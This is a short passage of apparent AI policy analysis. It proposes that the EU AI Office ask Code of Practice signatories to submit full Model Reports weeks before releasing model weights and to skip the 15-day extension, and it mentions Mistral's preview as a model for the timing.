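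The AI Office could solve much of the remaining problem by asking signatories to send the full Model Report some weeks before they publish weights, and not to use the 15-day extension. It already prefers informal dialogue with providers, so it could ask this without amending the Code. A preview like Mistral's would leave enough time if the company sent its report when the preview began and tested the final weights before releasing them.
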